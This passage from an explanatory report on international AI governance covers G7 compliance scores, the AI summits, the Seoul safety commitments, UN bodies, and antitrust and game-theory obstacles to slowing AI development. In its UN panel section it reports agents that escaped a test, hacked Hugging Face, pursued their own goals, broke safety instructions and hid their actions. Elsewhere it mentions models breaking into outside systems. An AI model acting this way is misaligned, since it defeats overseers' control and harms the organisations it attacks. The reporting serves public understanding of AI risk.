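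A hospital or bank on Anthropic's list therefore got some of what the Évian scheme would have given it, but its government gained no lasting right to access. This mattered in September, when a new version of Mythos went only to American organisations at first and the White House temporarily asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute.

Macron had said at Évian that ministers would finalise the platform of democracies in September. On 22 September Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation for AI safety, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The digital ministers discussed AI security at an online meeting on 20 October. The chair issued a statement that listed setting up a high-level group of specialists as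 one option, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a Japanese news report. A chair's statement carries less weight than a joint declaration because the country holding the presidency can issue it without every member agreeing to its wording.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the governments had set up either the platform or a trusted partner scheme for countries. Talks on a shared body had continued after the ban ended, but the demand for guaranteed access had not led to an agreement.

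Outside the G7, Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 finance ministers in August that frontier models could increase cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He called on authorities to support the responsible release of these models and on financial institutions to prepare to recover from attacks.

### How researchers score the G7's promises

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members do what their leaders promise. It selects some of the commitments from each summit and looks for relevant action by each member, usually before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The researchers average these marks and turn them into a percentage:

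percentage = 50 × (average mark + 1)

So partial compliance counts as 50%. If four of the eight members, counting the European Union, complied fully with a commitment and the other four complied partially, the average would be 0.5, which is published as 75%.

| Commitments | All members | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI and quantum technology, as counted in June 2026 | 74% | 76% |
| AI, quantum and digital technology, Kananaskis 2025 | 91% | 84% |
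| Priority commitments on AI since 2018, as counted in December 2025 | 92% | – |

The first two rows come from Kirton and the third from an earlier analysis by the G7 Research Group, which put average compliance across all subjects at 78%. Kirton does not explain the drop from 92% to 74% in six months. It probably reflects a different selection of commitments, since members are unlikely to have broken so many promises in that time. A single figure for compliance on AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which commitments it covers.

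The G7 Research Group concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits, but the scores support only the weaker claim that governments usually act in line with those promises. The American and British entries in the adoption roadmap suggest that governments would often have acted anyway. Vague promises are also easier to keep than precise ones, so the finance ministers could earn a high mark for Évian by holding the discussions that the leaders requested. The dispute over access will not lower anyone's score, because the leaders made no commitment about it.

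### National independence and joint rules

AI sovereignty means a country's ability to use and govern AI without needing another country's permission. Few governments could achieve it completely, since a frontier model needs advanced chips, huge amounts of electricity and expensive specialists. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the think tanks that advise the G7, argues that mid-sized economies cannot gather enough resources on their own. It proposes a shared computing cluster for public-interest research as a first step towards developing advanced models together.

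Canada had a similar idea, and in early June it announced a plan to help middle powers (countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China) develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Cohere had already bought the German start-up Aleph Alpha, and at Évian it looked for partners in the other G7 countries. Gomez said at the lunch that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable.

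The European Commission unveiled a technology sovereignty package the same month, including proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies. The package accompanied plans for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train advanced models. In November, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, von der Leyen said seven gigafactories would cost about €30 billion and Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole. Europe would still have to buy most of its advanced chips from American companies such as Nvidia, or from makers in Asia, as Al Majalla observes.

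These plans need not conflict with joint rules. Two countries can agree on how to test a model even if each prefers to buy domestic models. A government with a usable alternative can also negotiate more freely, which was the point of Macron's insurance policy. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 the European Union both unveiled its sovereignty package and joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals.

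American officials were less comfortable with the combination. That week, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" while announcing that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI opportunity. But the June ban had given allies a practical reason to want alternatives. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that demands for sovereignty would lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. A country can keep running such a model on its own computers regardless of what the US or Chinese government decides.

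The two aims are harder to reconcile if joint standards become a condition of access, as Lehane suggested. Washington could then threaten to withhold the next model unless an ally accepted American rules or regulated American companies less strictly. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in an essay for Brookings (2026) that the G7 should accept the companies' offer of standards but make them enforceable. Enforceable standards would protect the allies better if they also bound the American government, for example by requiring it to give notice and reasons before cutting off access, but no government at Évian publicly proposed this.

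Independence will also come too slowly to solve the problem that alarmed the allies in June, because an ally's own computing centres may take several years to build. A second-best model may be good enough to run a tax office, but a bank needs to find the weaknesses in its systems before attackers with a better model do. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by some months, so an ally without access to the closed models would have to defend its networks with weaker tools in the meantime.

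## AI summits and the United Nations

Most countries are not in the G7, but their banks and hospitals face the same AI-assisted attacks and want the same defensive tools. These countries can attend the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 if the host invites them, and they can take part in the United Nations (UN), where every member state has a seat. Some have also signed an AI treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union.

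| Forum | Members | Role of companies | Output | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Attend, and sometimes sign promises of their own | Declarations and company commitments | No permanent secretariat; each host sets a new agenda |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Some members work in the private sector | Yearly reports and short briefs | Presents its findings to the Global Dialogue |
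| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Take part alongside universities and civil society | A summary by the two co-chairs | Meets again in May 2027 |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Speak when invited | A briefing in September 2026 | None required |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Bound only through national measures | A treaty | Regular meetings of the parties |

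### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Main text | Who declined | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Declaration by ten countries and the EU; ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU | China, from the ministers' statement | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
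| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries | United States and United Kingdom | Investment, the environment and AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by 88 countries and international organisations | No major AI power | Adoption and development |

Rishi Sunak called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit and invited China, against the wishes of some in his own party. The signatories of the summit's declaration, including China and the United States, agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration created no new duties. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, met the leading developers and agreed that governments should have a part in testing models before and after release.

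South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together and dropped "safety" from its name. The leaders' declaration gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety. Ministers promised to agree, in time for the Paris summit, on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation, but they had not done so by then. The summit's most specific result came from the companies, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

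President Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. Macron used it to advertise more than €100 billion of planned private investment in French AI. The joint statement, which China signed, dealt mainly with access, sustainability and work. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Britain's government, by contrast, objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had given too little time to the dangers of AI.

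India's AI Impact Summit was the first of the AI summits held in a developing country. Its declaration, which was entirely voluntary, covered the spread of AI, skills, energy use and the sharing of tools. Developers also promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. This time the United States and Britain both signed the declaration. The United States could do so without changing its policy because the declaration created no global governance of AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his government totally rejected such governance.

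The shift was partly due to the hosts' priorities. France wanted investment, and India wanted affordable AI for its own population and for other developing countries. Governments had also begun to compete for data centres, and a new American administration had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. These causes had little to do with whether the risks had shrunk. The summer after the New Delhi summit, models from several developers broke into outside organisations' systems.

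### The Geneva summit of 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), a report from the Swiss news agency ATS, gives its motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and its two priorities as AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and the reliable and responsible use of AI. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge of pursuing these aims. It expects to spend nearly six million francs and says sponsors must have no influence.

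Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, also wants to involve developing countries and to connect standard-setting more closely with science and practical use, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The summit's motto could cover severe risks, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be on the agenda.

Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, report that Japan wants to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity". Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards. The G20 is much smaller than the UN but broader than the G7, because it includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa.

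### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Unlike the American promises of 2023, these commitments included firms from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

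Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The framework had to follow a chain of reasoning:

1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It should take advice on them from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate.
2. It assesses its models over their whole life, including before release, and watches how close they are to a threshold.
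3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches the threshold anyway. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is sufficient, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

A developer might decide, for instance, that a model must not give someone with basic training enough help to make a known biological weapon. It would test the model on the difficult steps. If the model helped too much, the developer could add filters and stronger security for the weights, then test again. If determined users still got around the filters, the developer would have to not release the model.

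The companies also promised to assign internal responsibility and resources for meeting these commitments, and to tell the public how they were carrying them out. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit.

The fourth step made the Seoul text stronger than the 2023 American promises or the Hiroshima code, neither of which describes a point at which a company must stop. But each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. A company that sets a threshold very high may never reach it.

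### Who met the deadline

By March 2025, a month after the deadline of the Paris summit, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models. Ten were from the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. The three Chinese companies and France's Mistral were not on the list.

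The count slightly overstates the companies' compliance, since xAI had published only a draft. The draft covered future models rather than those already in use, and xAI published a revised version in August 2025, missing its own May target. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only large developers with such frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the deadline probably prompted several others to write one.

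A company also has to follow the framework it publishes. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March without a safety report. Google had published a short initial report about three weeks after the model became available. It had called the March version experimental, though the public could already use it.

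### What developers have weakened

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and may now relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and keep its protection stronger than the rival's. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

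Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitment to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place first. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The policy's third version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company would still consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

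Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made a rule based on thresholds hard to apply. Governments had not followed with the regulation the company had hoped for. The strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the best-equipped states, might be beyond any single company. And if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone.

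In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The public may learn more from these reports than it did from the old policy. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

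The argument about rivals is serious, because a pause by one of several leading developers would gain little time. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and in 2024, when it signed in Seoul. The Seoul text contains no exception for a company whose competitors continue development, so Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the fourth step. No government held the company to account for the change.

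Some of the Seoul promises have since become legally binding through California's SB 53 and, less directly, the EU code of practice. Developers covered by these rules must have a safety framework, which eight signatories had not produced by March 2025. But California does not set a level of danger at which development must stop, so the commitments that have become law mostly concern documentation.

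### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the review, and its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute. An interim edition came out for the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates appeared between the full reports because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up.

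A team of researchers chaired by Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to change. At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it awkward for them to reject the findings afterwards, but it takes longer and lets diplomats argue about wording. Bengio's method lets the experts be blunter but makes it easier for governments to withhold their support. The United States declined to put its name to the 2026 edition, Bengio told Time, although it had commented on earlier drafts.

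The report mainly serves to give officials a common account of the evidence before a summit, which is especially useful to governments without a testing institute. It does not recommend policies. It relies on published research and what companies choose to reveal, so it cannot close the information gap between developers and governments.

### The UN's scientific panel

UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to create a UN scientific panel on AI. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly passed a single resolution that set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts inform governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do.

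The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, but serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel writes a yearly report and shorter briefs on urgent topics. It covers only non-military AI and may not prescribe policies. UN officials provide its secretariat but do not direct its scientific work or approve its findings.

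The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but when the appointments to the panel came up in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote. Few governments opposed the panel, but 72 of the 193 members did not vote, so the result is weaker evidence of how many cared about it.

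The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, as co-chairs. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, after about three months' work. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) highlighted the finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. The panel also covered jobs, education, culture, human rights and child safety, a much wider range of topics than Bengio's other report.

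The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. The brief covers the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Researchers had long thought that this would require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and the panel found all three in the incident. The immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that the uncertainty was not reassuring.

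This was fast for a UN body, coming about two months after the break-in. The panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is weaker evidence than it looks, since Bengio leads both and they draw on much of the same research. But the panel adds legitimacy, because a government that distrusts a review run from London may accept one whose members the General Assembly appointed.

### The Global Dialogue

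More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on a blog about international law, examines the delegations' statements for common themes. The delegations were divided on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, whereas the Group of 77 and China did not mention rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Japan nor Türkiye mentioned human rights. Few delegations made definite proposals for keeping AI from endangering peace. According to the analysis, universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the only theme that could produce commitments.

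Leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence that a government opposes them, and Japan in particular has signed many texts that mention them. But speeches show a government's priorities.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) highlights child protection as a recurring concern. In it, Joris de Mooij argues that including everyone gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard for members to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

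The next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will lead it and must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. The first co-chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the scope, the priorities and the kind of institution they wanted.

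### The American position

The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI in principle, not just to particular texts. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Jacob Helberg of the State Department attacked digital sovereignty in June 2026 and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning the ability to contribute to new technology in partnership with other market economies.

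Kratsios repeated the objection on 23 September, when France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Amodei and Sam Altman both asked for international safeguards. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei wanted countries to agree on common testing standards and ways to verify what models can do. Kratsios answered that such worries were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. China took the opposite side (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). The year before, it had proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai.

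The American view is defensible, because a universal body would give rival states a say over American companies and might take years to write rules for models that are out of date within months. But the offer to share the benefits was harder to believe because the US government had cut off all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three months earlier.

*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted President Trump, who wished to leave AI "exactly where it is", with other leaders, even China's Xi Jinping. But the White House was not completely isolated, as Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that his country would not regulate AI pre-emptively and would limit the liability of companies that use AI agents.

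### What developing countries asked for

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier. Many speakers from developing countries worried more about being left without AI than about it getting out of control.

Jahangir and Hendrix collected the main demands. Barbados wanted rules that every state had had a chance to shape. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo supported a proposed fund to build countries' AI capacity, and pointed out that AI hardware depends on minerals such as its own cobalt. South Africa also linked AI to minerals and wanted more of the processing done in Africa. India defended each country's right to develop its own models. Türkiye called for a UN convention.

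Nigeria and Pakistan addressed the safety debate directly. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Its concern was that if a few rich countries decide which models are too dangerous to share, they will keep the strongest defences as well as the strongest weapons. The American trusted partner programme already works somewhat like this.

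Some of these demands conflict. Wider access to the most capable models makes misuse harder to prevent, particularly if developers release the weights. Computing power, training and older models would be easier to share safely, but countries that have waited for technology before may see them as second best.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for AI safety measures: testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and a possible international institution. According to Norway, 22 leaders supported the call at launch.

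### Singapore's proposal for a framework convention

Singapore joined that call, and on 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, rogue actors using them to make weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

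A framework convention starts with general principles and a permanent body, and leaves the exact duties for later agreements. For example, countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and added emission targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. For AI, a first treaty might require members to report serious incidents and meet every year. A later protocol could specify which tests a model must undergo once the science is better.

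Balakrishnan also suggested an institution for common technical standards, and mentioned the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would be very different models. The ITU coordinates standards and radio frequencies, which countries mostly follow because their networks would not work together otherwise. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. AI developers benefit from shared technical standards but have much less reason to welcome inspectors.

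The proposal is at an early stage. Balakrishnan offered no draft, and the day before the speech he was still asking "do we need a UN convention on AI?", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). The climate example also shows that the method can be slow and can fail. The Kyoto Protocol did not take effect until 2005, the United States never ratified it, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the climate convention itself.

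### The Council of Europe convention

One treaty on AI already exists, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the 46-member Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. Non-members including the United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate it, and all three later signed, as did the EU and the United Kingdom. Governments that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life, and must give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. The duties are fairly firm for public authorities, but each government may choose whether to apply the treaty's rules to private companies or use other measures to the same end. The treaty exempts activities that protect national security and most research and development before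 a system is in use. It was not written mainly for frontier developers, and it has no compute threshold, compulsory model tests or fines.

### Breadth and depth

Across the summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while the texts became steadily less demanding of frontier developers. The larger group does not necessarily explain the weaker texts, because 28 countries as different as China, Kenya and the United States agreed to mention catastrophic harm in the Bletchley Declaration. Later hosts chose other subjects, and the American government changed. The Bletchley Declaration was also easy to sign because it required nothing of its signatories.

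In the firmest promise made at the summits, sixteen companies said in Seoul that they would hold back any model they could not make safe. They could be specific because each company would write its own rules, but this also meant that Anthropic could change its position without anyone else's approval. A treaty would be harder to leave quietly, but the governments that most want one have few frontier developers in their countries for it to bind.

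Broad membership still helps with some tasks. An AI agent can break into a computer in any country, as Australia found with its Medicare portal, so an incident-reporting system works better the more governments join it. They would not have to agree about human rights or the pace of development to take part. The UN panel also gains credibility from its wide membership, and it does not have to weaken its findings, since its experts do not need the approval of 193 governments.

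Testing and limits on release depend much more on the few states where developers train their models. A small group that included the United States could do more here than the whole General Assembly could without the United States. Countries outside the group would have to trust its judgement, though, and Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping suggests that many would not. The group could respond by publishing its standards, letting others join on the same terms and sharing the defensive tools. But the United States, which such a group would need, argued at the Security Council against building anything of the kind.

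## Whether companies and states could agree to limit development

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments sets its own limits on dangerous models. No group of companies or governments has yet agreed on a shared limit, such as a maximum size for training runs or a maximum rate of progress. The SAFE AI Act draft would let the US government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, but the limit would apply in only one country. Rival companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. States face no such law, but they would struggle to check whether other states were complying.

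### Calls for a slower pace

Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Dario Amodei, signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, pointed out that the industry was asking the US government to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

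A company that stops by itself, though, may lose customers and investors to rivals that carry on. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
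3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Because AI had begun to speed up its own development, Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, but he did not want them to halt training. In November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves on their own.

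### Why competition law deters a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices or restricting output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A company may slow development on its own, but if rivals agree to delay better models, customers can claim that the companies have restricted output. A company that commits a criminal violation can be fined up to $100 million, and people who sue successfully receive three times their losses.

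Good intentions do little to protect agreements between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Agreements to slow innovation can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

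Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of such cases may deter useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Protecting this kind of work has wide support. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked regulators for legal "safe harbors" for joint work on safety and cybersecurity. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) wanted them for model evaluation and for sharing information about misuse. But it said that rivals who exchange plans for future innovation should remain "highly suspect", and a joint slowdown would require rivals to exchange such plans.

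### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Amodei wrote in his September essay that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Going ahead without an exemption or legislation is reasonable for joint testing or warnings about attacks, but much riskier for a shared limit on progress.

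On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The complaint contains no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

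The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since executives may hold similar opinions without one. American law also generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government for regulation. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the lawsuit, which makes it harder to argue that the companies had slowed down much.

The Trump administration was unsympathetic to the waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and antitrust exemptions, though he described this as his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one. Some senators were more receptive and had at one point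 secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on whether rivals that slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards, and another preferred regulation to any agreement between developers. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors, so their informed opinions can't be read as a survey of the profession.

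Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a letter from the Justice Department would not bind courts or stop private lawsuits, so companies would probably still avoid agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI. If Congress imposed the limit, each company could comply without making an agreement with its rivals.

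### When restraint is stable

Axios likened the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better if both cooperated, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The same reasoning can apply to two states, A and B. In this illustration with invented numbers, each state either restrains its developers or lets them race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

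| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 9 by racing and 6 by restraining. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by restraining. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. They end up with 3 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had restrained.

Now suppose they sign an agreement under which a cheater who is caught pays a penalty. Cheating does not pay if:

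chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

The gain from cheating is 9 − 6 = 3. With a penalty of 10, the chance of detection must be above 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, to deter it. At 40%, a cheater can expect 9 − 4 = 5, which is less than the 6 it would get by keeping the agreement. At 20%, it can expect 7, so it does better by cheating.

This result assumes that the penalty is large compared with the gain, that the other side can impose it, and that it does so before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. If cheating brought a gain of 12, a penalty of 10 would not deter it even if detection were certain. A state with an overwhelming lead in AI might also ignore the penalty.

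Restraint can also be stable without penalties if racing is dangerous for the racer. Suppose the risk of losing control of its own models cuts a lone racer's payoff from 9 to 5. Each state then prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. If it expects the other to race, it still races, because 3 is better than 1. The states therefore mainly need to reassure each other that they won't race. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about which of these two situations states are in.

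### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the best level of safety for each works out as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

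safety = range of capability ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

Enmity is 1 if a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it does not mind who wins. With a capability range of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both choose full safety.

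Information can make the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams know exactly how capable each of them is, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. That lead averages a third of the range of possible capabilities, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Inspectors may therefore do better to report whether a state is keeping an agreement than to reveal how advanced its AI systems are. But this model of the race assumes that the winner takes everything and that the teams cannot make enforceable agreements, so its percentages are not forecasts.

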